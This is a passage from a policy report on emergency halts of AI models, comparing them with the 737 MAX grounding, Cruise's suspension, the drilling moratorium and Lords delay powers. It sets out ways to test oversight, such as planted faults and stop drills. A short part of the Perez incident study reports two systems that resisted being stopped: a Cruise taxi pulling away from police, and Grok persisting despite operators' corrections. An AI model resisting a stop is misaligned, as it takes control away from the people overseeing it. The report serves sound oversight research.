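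The other regulators acted on suspicion, while the FAA waited for evidence that linked the crashes. Waiting delayed the FAA by at most two days, and no 737 MAX crashed in that time. The FAA's earlier decision to allow flights to continue after the first crash did far more damage. When it made its estimate of 15 crashes, the FAA already knew that MCAS had played a part in the first one. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

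### The terms of the grounding order

Federal law lets the head of the FAA issue an order that takes effect immediately in a safety emergency. The order, published as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is less than two pages long. In it, the FAA describes both crashes and the new evidence, and finds only that the similarities between the crashes justify investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA did not have to prove that MCAS had caused either crash.

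The order grounded every 737 MAX in the United States and those flown by U.S. airlines anywhere else. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and companies could get permits to fly without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. An order against an AI model would need a similar exception, because engineers have to run a model to diagnose and repair it.

The order had no expiry date and would last until the FAA decided the emergency was over. But the law required the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal court of appeals. An airline that ignored the order could lose its operating certificate.

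### Where delegated certification had failed

The FAA had not examined all of the aircraft's design itself. Under a programme mandated by Congress, it delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees with special permission check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. Critics quoted by Good Morning America consider this arrangement a conflict of interest.

In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and how it responded to false sensor readings. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't change the design adequately, and the employee didn't pass the concerns on to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but no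 rule required Boeing to disclose the test.

The House committee report's account of these events rests largely on Boeing's and the FAA's own records, although Democratic staff wrote the report and its language is harsh. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, an FAA draft review still found that MCAS complied with the rules. Delegation had left the FAA with orderly paperwork, while people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing. A public authority could end up in the same position if it accepted OpenAI's internal reviewers' approval of a safety case without seeing the objections they had considered.

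### Repair, validation and return

The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing and the airlines had to address before the aircraft could fly again:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software uses both of the aircraft's sensors |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It can activate only once each time the nose rises too high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots' controls | The software stops while pilots still have enough control |
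| The crews could not manage the failure and its many effects | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare computer failure required a quick response from the pilots | A monitor detects the wrong commands and shuts them down |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor without noticing | An independent check after each repair, and a test on every aircraft |

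Engineers found the rare computer failure by reviewing the whole system. The repair also revealed new faults. In January 2020, the updated software stopped the flight computers on a test aircraft from starting properly, although it had worked in simulators. Early predictions that a simple software change would soon return the aircraft to service were far too optimistic.

This time the FAA did not let Boeing's employees approve the changes to MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), more than 40 of its staff worked full time on the review, for a total of over 60,000 hours. A separate board, including experts from NASA and the US Air Force, checked Boeing's proposals. None of its members had taken part in the original certification. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped to test the new pilot training. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) also records a public comment period and a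 two-hour flight in September 2020 piloted by the agency's head.

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but a new rule required airlines to modify each existing American aircraft before its next flight. Airlines also had to train their pilots and, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, test each aircraft's sensors and make a readiness flight. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) explains that the grounding order stayed in force for those aircraft until the new rule took effect. Airlines therefore had no period in which they could legally fly an unrepaired aircraft. FAA inspectors examined every newly built aircraft individually.

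Other countries made their own decisions. Canada and the EU cleared the aircraft in January 2021 with additional requirements, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

The steps were therefore a halt, an investigation, a repair, validation by people who had not approved the original design, and a return to service under conditions. An AI authority could follow the same steps, but probably not at the same pace, because companies replace their leading models within months and a 20-month halt would amount to a permanent ban. It would also need many more experts than most governments have. At 1,800 working hours a year, the FAA's review took about 33 person-years, roughly a quarter of a year's work for the EU's entire 125-person AI Office. Repair would be easier, because an AI company can fix a model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas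 airlines had to modify hundreds of aircraft one at a time.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

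Cruise's staff met the department the next day. The department later said they had shown it the video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out.

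On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect and no end date. Its reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The company could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. The department told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, but said it would not approve an application until the company had met the requirements to its satisfaction.

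Cruise made the technical repair quickly. In November, it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. The second problem was much harder to fix. Cruise's chief executive resigned that month, and a year later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service, so the suspension was probably only one of the causes.

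The department could test whether a car stayed still after a crash, but it had no way to test whether Cruise would be honest about the next crash. An AI authority would have the same difficulty with a company that had hidden an incident. It could require the company to give outsiders direct access to its records for a year after the restart, so that the authority would not have to rely on the company's word.

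### The deepwater drilling moratorium

A halt may also cover companies that have done nothing wrong. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, ordered a six-month moratorium on new wells in water more than 500 feet deep, which stopped work on 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued on 7 June.

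Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium 15 days later in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and Feldman thought this one probably was. Salazar had inferred from one rig's failure that every deepwater rig was an imminent danger, without explaining why he had chosen 500 feet or why a narrower order would not be enough. A department report also troubled the judge because its summary implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. The engineers had reviewed the report's safety recommendations, and several publicly objected to the halt.

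Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and did so on 12 July. The second moratorium was based on the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth of water, though it stopped mostly the same rigs. In a much longer explanation, Salazar argued that companies had not shown they could drill safely or contain a blowout, and that the response to the current spill was using most of the equipment needed to respond to another.

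Feldman thought the department had defied him and held it in contempt of court. In 2012, a federal appeals court overturned the contempt finding by two votes to one, because his injunction had barred the department only from enforcing the first moratorium. The appeals court never decided whether that moratorium was lawful, since Salazar had replaced it before the court could rule. The companies won their case but still could not drill, although Salazar gave better reasons for the second moratorium.

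Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. Companies then had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout. The department did not approve the first new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011, so in practice the halt lasted about nine months for the industry.

Estimates of the job losses varied widely. A Louisiana industry association assumed that each idle rig could put up to 1,400 jobs at risk, or about 46,000 for all 33 rigs. In a study for an industry advocacy group, Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, predicted the loss of about 8,000 jobs in the Gulf region and 12,000 nationally. The department's July estimate was about 23,000. By September, a government study had reduced the figure to between 8,000 and 12,000, partly because rig owners had kept most of their workers and used the time for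 maintenance. The highest estimates had assumed that owners would dismiss the crews of idle rigs. An AI company that can reassign its chips and engineers might overestimate the losses from a halt in the same way.

### Orders from a court and orders that take effect at once

Salazar's order took effect before any judge had seen it, and Hornbeck had to sue to stop it. In merger cases, the government must persuade a judge before it can block a merger. That protects companies better but takes longer, although courts can act quickly in an emergency. In November 1971, when stagnant air trapped dangerous smoke over Birmingham, Alabama, the Environmental Protection Agency woke a federal judge in the middle of the night and got an order requiring 23 companies to cut their emissions.

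The agency went to court because the Clean Air Act gave it no power to issue such an order itself. Congress later gave it that power. If pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" and a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue an order that takes effect immediately. The order lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues before then. If it does sue, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

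In May 2021, the agency used this power against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil droplets. It ordered the refinery to stop for 60 days. On 12 July, just before the order lapsed, the government filed a lawsuit along with an agreement setting conditions for a restart. The deadline had forced officials to go to court, although by then the company had decided to close the refinery indefinitely.

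| Power | When the halt begins | If nobody acts | Who must go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger injunction | When a judge orders it | The merger goes ahead | The government |
| Clean Air Act emergency order | At once | It lapses after 60 days | The government, to extend it |
| Drilling moratorium | At once | It ends on a set date | Anyone who objects |
| 737 MAX grounding | At once | It continues | Anyone who objects |

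The Clean Air Act's arrangement seems the best model for an AI emergency. An official could act within hours, but a mistaken or spiteful order would expire after 60 days unless the official could defend it to a judge. Officials may need longer than that to understand a complex fault, but the judge can extend the order, so they would not have to prove everything by the deadline.

### What an order to halt an AI model should contain

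The FAA gave its reasons for grounding the 737 MAX on the day it acted, in less than two pages. *Hornbeck* shows that the reasons must also justify the scope of a halt. If an authority stops every model above a certain level because one has failed, it should explain what the others have in common with the failed one. The EU's AI Act already gives model providers, among other procedural rights, a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, a chance to respond first. By Anthropic's account, the letter that took Fable 5 offline gave no such detail.

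The order should also name the fault, the tests that the repair must pass and who will judge the results. In the opening example, the authority might let the company release the model once outside testers had tried the school-exercise trick and a set number of variations without success. It could revise the conditions if investigators found something worse, as the FAA did, but it should publish the change. AI law is weakest on this point. Perez found that none of the seven laws with binding provisions on stopping fully sets out when a system may resume operation. He describes the return of Anthropic's models as a staged reopening that depended on evidence, and says these laws almost entirely neglect that kind of reopening.

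An appeal can shorten a halt only if it is decided before the halt ends. Judge Martin Feldman took 15 days to block the 2010 US moratorium on deepwater drilling, which was quick for a federal court. At that speed, a ruling on the lawsuit that Legion LegalTech filed over Fable 5 on 23 June would have come on 8 July, a week after the model had returned. An emergency order on AI might therefore lapse after 14 days unless the authority has applied to a designated judge who is cleared to read secret evidence. Customers should be able to appeal too, since a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to. In the EU, a company can challenge the Commission in the General Court. A full case there usually takes more than a year, though the court's president can suspend a measure sooner.

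Someone senior may also override a halt, or the experts who want one. The House committee's staff describe several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The staff could not establish which FAA leaders knew of the estimate of 15 crashes while the 737 MAX was still flying. A rule could require anyone who lifts, narrows or refuses a halt against expert advice to sign and date a record of the decision that includes their reasons and the dissenting advice. The record could stay secret for a time if it contained sensitive details. Neither the AI laws described earlier nor the published conditions on OpenAI's safety committee appear to require such a record.

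A halt order also has to protect the evidence. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, a whistleblower alleged that airline staff had opened the aircraft's maintenance records the next day, although the rules required the records to be sealed. Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that supposedly showed a repair to the Lion Air aircraft because they showed a different aircraft. AI evidence is even easier to lose, since a company can replace a faulty model within minutes and delete its logs automatically. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act and China's rules on human-like services both require companies to keep records, but Perez finds no law that fully specifies what a company must preserve.

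Before repairs begin, an authority could order the company to preserve the halted version, its safeguards and its logs. Giving officials a copy of the weights would create another place to steal them from. The company could instead keep the files and give the authority a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later altered a file, its fingerprint would no longer match.

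## How often delay powers are used, and what rare use shows

Most bodies that can order a halt seldom do. This may be because companies fix faults before anyone objects, or because the bodies let faulty products through. The British House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, has been able to delay laws since 1911, and its record shows that counting how often a power is used can be misleading.

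### The Lords' power to delay

Before 1911 the Lords could veto bills that the elected House of Commons had passed. In 1909 they blocked the government's budget, and two general elections followed in 1910. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the veto with a power to delay bills for up to two years, according to UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts*. The Lords can delay a money bill, which deals only with tax or public spending, for up to a month. They kept their veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority cannot by itself postpone the next election.

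Under the 1911 Act, the Commons had to pass the same bill in three successive sessions of Parliament to override the Lords (Hansard Society, 2024). A session usually lasts about a year. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced the requirement to two sessions and the delay to about one year. A year must now pass between the Commons' vote on the bill's principles in the first session and their final vote in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. In practice, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the Lords will have delayed a bill for at least 13 months before the Commons can override them.

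The bill's text must stay the same, apart from updated dates and changes that the Lords themselves made. The Commons can attach a list of suggested amendments to show where they would compromise. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill meets the conditions, and no court can question the certificate. If the Commons don't pass the bill again, it fails, so the default when the delay ends favours the Lords.

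A Labour government shortened the delay the Lords could impose in 1949 because it expected them to obstruct its plan to nationalise the iron and steel industry. The Lords rejected the change in June and September 1948, and the government used the 1911 procedure to pass it without their consent the next year. UK Parliament notes that the Iron and Steel Bill then became law without the new Act. The House of Lords Library records that some constitutional lawyers doubted the 1911 Act could be used to amend itself. Britain's highest court settled the question in 2005, when it rejected a challenge by supporters of hunting.

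Seven bills have become law without the Lords' consent, the first three under the 1911 rules and the other four after the cut:

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Gave Ireland a parliament of its own, though war postponed it and it never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay to about one year |
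| War Crimes Act 1991 | Let British courts try people living in Britain for certain war crimes committed in German-held territory in the Second World War |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced voting by party list |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Lowered the age of consent for gay men to match that for everyone else |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales |

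The Hunting Act 2004 was still the latest act passed under the Parliament Acts in February 2026, according to LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026), and no other bill seems to have been passed this way by early December. The government has nevertheless kept the procedure ready, publishing guidance for officials, *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), 15 years after the procedure was last used.

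Three other times, the Commons sent a bill back in a second session and the Lords then agreed to it. One was a Scottish temperance bill of 1913, and the other two were Labour bills of the 1970s on trade unions and on the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. In the LabourList article, a public lawyer argues that the Act "is rarely used because it rarely has to be used". The Lords know that the Commons will win if it insists, so they seldom refuse. A body that holds a delay power, like the people it oversees, can therefore hold back because of how it expects others to react.

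### Delays that the list of seven leaves out

The list counts overrides, so it omits any bill that the Lords delayed and the Commons then gave up. A recent example is the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live seek help to end their lives. The Commons passed it in June 2025 by 23 votes, down from 55 at an earlier stage. In the Lords, members proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and seven of them tabled or sponsored over 800, according to Nation.Cymru's *Assisted dying Bill to fall but issue not going away, say campaigners* (2026). The bill ran out of time on 24 April 2026, so the Lords stopped it without ever voting against it.

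Supporters of the assisted dying bill hoped to use the Parliament Acts. Charlie Falconer, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, thought it could become law in spring 2027, according to The Independent's *Assisted dying supporters reject bullying claims as use of Parliament Act raised*. An opponent called using the Acts the "nuclear option", while a former Commons clerk called it ordinary legal procedure. The plan also depended partly on luck, because the government was neutral and an MP who had won debating time in a ballot had to be willing to use it on the bill.

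An identical bill returned to the Commons, and on 11 September MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. The override required a majority of MPs to support the bill in both sessions, and the bill had lost its majority by the second.

Opponents say the Lords exposed serious flaws. More than 100 members of the Lords replied, in a letter reported in LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*, that a small minority had used delaying tactics and undermined trust in the chamber. The delay may have given MPs time to notice real problems or given campaigners time to press MPs, and we can't tell which from the vote. A count of formal refusals would leave out this case and most of the delays Zico Kolter described at OpenAI, where his committee often slowed a model by asking for more information.

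Even a threat of delay can win a concession. In December 2026 Lord Caine, a former Conservative minister, proposed that the Lords should not begin detailed work on the government's Northern Ireland Troubles Bill until ministers had held a public consultation. According to London Business News' *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat*, the bill will fall if it has not passed by 29 April 2027, so a long consultation might have prevented it from passing. The bill was in the governing party's manifesto, and under the Salisbury Convention the Lords do not vote down such bills. It passed its second reading, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026). Head Topics' *UK Government Averts Crisis as Lords Drop Northern Ireland Legacy Bill Challenge*, a summary on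 a news aggregator, adds that the Conservatives withdrew their proposal after ministers accepted a motion regretting parts of the bill. If so, the government gave up very little, since the motion did not change the bill's text.

Other concessions are larger. The Lords often defeat the government on particular clauses, more than 100 times in the 2021–22 session alone. In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), Meg Russell, a political scientist at University College London, and Maria Sciara found that the Lords got most or all of what they wanted in about four defeats out of ten. Ministers could have overturned every one of these defeats in the Commons and, if necessary, waited a year, but they often preferred to change the bill.

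Counting defeats still misses the changes that ministers make to avoid defeat. In *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), Russell and Daniel Gover followed more than 4,000 proposed amendments to 12 government bills. Ministers proposed nearly all the amendments that succeeded, but most of the changes that mattered responded to pressure from members of the Commons or the Lords. Officials also told Russell and Gover that they considered Parliament's likely objections while drafting a bill. No vote records this influence, so the evidence for it comes mainly from interviews, and officials may misremember why they left a clause out.

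### How often three bodies use their powers

The two American waiting periods described earlier, for drug trials and mergers, produce better statistics because every company has to file an application or notice. *Investigational New Drug applications* (2016), by Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, examined one year of applications to test drugs on people and found that the FDA had placed about 9 per cent of them on clinical hold. The two competition agencies publish a yearly count of their second requests for information about mergers.

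| Power | Period | Denominator | Rate of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a drug trial | One year, in a study published in 2016 | New applications to test a drug on people | About 9% | Lapteva and Pariser |
| Second request in a merger | Fiscal year 2023 | 1,805 reported deals | About 2% (37 deals) | The agencies' annual report |
| Law passed over the Lords' objection | 1911 to 2026 | Several thousand Acts | Far below 1% (7 Acts) | UK Parliament |

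A clinical hold means that the FDA has found a specific deficiency, whereas a second request may turn up nothing wrong, so these figures don't show that the FDA is four times as strict as the competition agencies. The figure for the Lords measures how often the Commons overrode a delay, so it would fall if either the Lords became more timid or governments became more willing to compromise.

The denominators also differ. Merger lawyers advise clients against deals that the agencies would probably fight, and those deals never appear among the 1,805. Drug companies can consult the FDA before they apply, and the FDA tries to settle problems by discussion before it orders a hold. A rate therefore describes only the cases that remain after companies and regulators have tried to avoid a formal intervention. OpenAI's safety committee has no known rate, because Kolter gave the number of formal requests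 for delay (two) but not the number of models the committee had reviewed.

### A calculation of anticipated reaction

A small model shows how much the avoided cases can matter. Suppose a developer knows that its AI model has a fault. It will repair the fault before release if:

cost of the repair < chance of a halt × cost of the halt

Suppose a halt costs the developer 100, and repair costs are spread evenly between 0 and 90 across many faulty models. If the safety body halts 90 per cent of faulty releases, a developer that leaves a fault in place expects to lose 90, so every developer makes the repair and the body never halts a release. If the body halts only 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and only one developer in 45 makes the repair. Nearly all the faulty models then go to release, and the body halts about 2 per cent of them.

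The outcomes for other bodies, as shares of all the models that began with a fault, would be:

| Chance that the body halts a faulty release | Repaired beforehand | Halted | Released with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| 45% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 88% | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the table, a body that catches 88 per cent of faulty releases orders the same number of halts as one that catches 2 per cent, but the first lets through 0.3 per cent of the faulty models and the second almost 96 per cent. The body that catches 45 per cent orders the most halts, because half the developers still risk a faulty release and it stops many of them.

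The number of halts also depends on how much a halt costs the developer. If a halt cost only 20, even a body that halted 90 per cent of faulty releases would persuade only a fifth of developers to make the repair, and it would have to halt 72 per cent of all the models that began with a fault. A company has less reason to be careful beforehand if it can resume a halted drug trial by sending in a missing document than if a halt will make its product launch collapse. A high rate of use may therefore mean only that halts cost companies little.

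Deterrence as an explanation for rare use assumes that developers know about their models' faults, and in frontier AI they often don't. OpenAI learned of some failures in its model for long tasks only after employees had begun using it. Suppose the threat of a halt makes developers fix every fault they know about, but they are unaware of one in ten. A body that catches 90 per cent of faulty releases would then halt 9 per cent of the models that were originally faulty, whereas it would halt none if developers knew about every fault. A complete absence of halts would therefore be a bad sign. Deterrence is a more convincing explanation where faults are familiar and companies can test for them, as with missing paperwork, than where developers don't anticipate them.

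### Credit Suisse and the Swiss regulator

Drastic powers may not deter companies that don't expect the regulator to use them. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had gone through years of scandals and heavy losses by March 2023, when the government arranged its sale to its rival UBS to prevent a collapse.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, would have ranked highly if judged by how actively it supervised Credit Suisse. In its December 2023 report on the bank's crisis, FINMA counted 108 inspections there between 2018 and 2022. They produced 382 points that required action, and FINMA rated the risk in 113 of them as high or critical. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012.

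Yet the bank's conduct didn't improve enough, and FINMA never used its most severe power, withdrawing the bank's licence. In December 2024, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that FINMA's supervision had been only partly effective and criticised it for relaxing the bank's capital requirements. FINMA argues that it had reached the limits of its authority, since it could not impose fines and Swiss law made it hard to hold individual managers responsible.

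These explanations are compatible. Withdrawing the licence would have closed a bank whose failure could have damaged the whole financial system, so its managers had little reason to expect FINMA to do it. In the calculation above, an enormous penalty multiplied by a chance close to zero gives almost no incentive to fix problems. FINMA's other measures were easier to use but apparently too weak. FINMA lacked a measure in between that would have hurt the bank without destroying it.

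The gap is relevant to AI because a permanent ban on a widely used model could be as hard to order as the closure of a big bank, and a company might reasonably doubt that any official would order one. A two-week hold on a single release harms the public much less, so the company has more reason to believe an official would impose it. The threat of a hold may therefore change the company's behaviour more than the threat of a ban.

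### Perez's study of AI incidents

The best count of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system comes from Perez, whose survey of AI laws appeared earlier. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He excluded 80 that he had used to develop his method and another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

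Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately, using written instructions that he had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements by rules that he had registered before applying them to the whole set. The results were:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
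| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| An automatic stop built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Officials and judges together stopped 99 systems, or about 8 per cent. The built-in "kill switch" dominates public discussion but was the rarest kind of stop.

This rate is more useful than those for drug trials and mergers because its denominator consists of things that went wrong. In the calculation above, the share of faulty releases that a body halts is the same as its chance of halting one, however many developers it deters. A complete record of faulty releases would therefore measure a body's strength directly. But the database contains only reported cases, and a case is less likely to be reported if the company quietly stops the system before it hurts anyone. The true share of stops is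 probably above 20 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

The definition of a stop also matters. Perez does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. He therefore excludes a 2016 case in which a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and the mall took its robots out of service within days. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, although that harm was also complete. Presumably he counts it because Uber interrupted a continuing programme, but the mall arguably did the same.

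The two language models chose the same kind of stop in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because most incidents involve no stop. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although Perez points out that this measure gives low scores when one answer is so common. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share with no stop from 80 to 86 per cent. None of these problems changes the broad finding that people seldom interrupt a harmful system.

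It is harder to say whether this was neglect. Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one, and found that it was, at least in principle, in every case. In 340 of them (35 per cent), somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. He judged that in 506 of these the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, engineers would first have had to build the technology. So in most of the incidents without a stop, no one had an adequate power to use.

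Those figures are much less certain than the main one. The language models' judgements of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60 per cent of incidents. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can yet screen such content reliably in advance, so another researcher could class many of these cases as technical.

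By contrast, the missing element was legal in only 20 per cent of cases of physical harm and 14 per cent of cases involving agents, though the second figure is based on just 35 incidents. A new law would help less in these cases unless engineers also built something for officials to use.

Agents were nonetheless more likely to be stopped than simpler systems, at 32 per cent compared with 18 per cent. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch agents more warily or because agents are more dangerous. He also warns that the autonomy classifications were among the least reliable parts of the data. Only two of the 1,213 systems resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was xAI's Grok chatbot, which kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

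The study covers few cases like the ones that prompted the current proposals. It looks at systems already in use, so it would not include a hold that kept a dangerous model from release. The database version that Perez used also predates the suspension of Anthropic's models and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Evidence that separates deterrence from neglect

In the calculation, the strong body and the weak one order the same number of halts but let through very different numbers of faults. The simplest way to tell them apart is therefore to count the serious faults found in models after a body has let them through. If a body has halted nothing in two years and outsiders have found a dozen dangerous faults in models it reviewed, deterrence is a poor explanation for the lack of halts. This test takes time, and it fails if nobody looks for faults after release or if companies can hide them.

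A body can also publish how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the most informative number about control, and warn against treating a count of stops as a score. They want each company to name the person who owns a decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and report figures that someone else can check, including how many decisions were challenged, how many changed and how many were stopped.

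In the opening example, the record might show that the committee asked about the school-exercise trick on Tuesday and engineers changed the safeguards on Friday, before anyone ordered a hold. It would then show that the committee had made a difference, even though the number of halts was zero. Someone would still have to check that the new safeguards worked, because a regulator can raise many problems without getting them fixed, as FINMA's 382 points show.

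The number could also be misleading if a company deliberately submitted weak plans so that it could be seen to improve them. An outside examiner could guard against this by sampling the changes and asking whether the first version was a serious proposal.

A body that has never needed to order a halt can still prove that it is able to. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation. Failing that, they would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. A company could hold a drill by suspending a training run without warning and timing how long it takes to stop. OpenAI's experience on 20 September suggests why this is worthwhile. A run that should have stopped automatically didn't, and staff then took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

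A drill of that kind tests only the switch. To test the judgement of the people who decide whether to use it, an independent examiner could plant a known fault in some of the models that a committee reviews and count how many of them it holds back. If the committee caught 18 out of 20, the rarity of its delays would probably reflect deterrence. If it caught only one, that rarity would suggest that it was missing real faults. The planted faults would have to resemble those in real models, and the committee must not know which models contain them.

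Finally, a body can record each occasion on which it considered a halt and decided against one, with the evidence it had, its reasons and a date for looking again. Readers could then tell a considered refusal from inattention, which they cannot do with Perez's 340 unused stops. At OpenAI, the responders who let the security test continue on 27 June logged that decision, so investigators could later see that they had considered a halt and misjudged the danger. The published accounts describe no such decision in late May, when another team saw agents on the open internet. The June failure calls for better judgement or a lower threshold, and the May failure calls for a rule about who must be told.

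## Why a delay is accepted, resisted or avoided

A company ordered to hold back a model will usually have lawyers, political allies and a strong financial reason to resist. Most oversight bodies lack the staff to fight every company in court, so they depend on companies, other officials and the public to accept most of their decisions.

### Mandate, procedure and results

An authority has legitimacy if people think they ought to obey it even when they dislike its decisions. The sociologist Max Weber thought people obey modern officials mainly because the law gives the office its powers. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people may accept a government, that they chose it and that it solves their problems. His colleague in the field, Vivien Schmidt, added the quality of the process by which it makes decisions. For a body that delays AI models, the three sources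 of legitimacy would be a lawful mandate, a fair procedure and good results.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was weak on all three. Lawyers doubted that export law applied, Anthropic complained that it got no details, and its later tests suggested that the halt had protected almost nobody. Anthropic still obeyed because it faced civil and criminal penalties if it refused. But penalties alone are a poor way to get a company to report a fault that officials don't know about. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the government's use of blunt tools to the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks.

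The best-known research on fair procedure is by the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. People who felt this obligation reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of punishment. For those who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment affected their view of the authorities more than a favourable outcome did. They cared about having a chance to speak, and about whether officials were neutral, respectful and sincere.

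Tyler relied on what people said about themselves, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. An experiment in Queensland, Australia, tested cause and effect more directly. Police used a more respectful and informative script at 30 randomly chosen roadside breath-test operations and their usual routine at 30 others. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, but a similar experiment in Scotland did not find this improvement.

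An AI company that stands to lose billions will also be more calculating about its interests than a driver at a roadblock. Fair procedure may matter more to the company's engineers, who decide how much to tell an investigator. In the opening example, they would probably help more readily if the committee showed them the evidence, heard their reply and tested other models for the same fault.

### How the House of Lords protects its power by limiting it

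The unelected House of Lords has kept its power to delay laws partly by showing restraint. In 1945 Labour won a large majority in the Commons while Conservatives dominated the Lords. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers and later became Marquess of Salisbury, agreed with his Labour counterpart, Viscount Addison, on what became the Salisbury convention. Under this convention, which no court enforces, the Lords would not vote down bills promised in the government's manifesto or wreck them with amendments.

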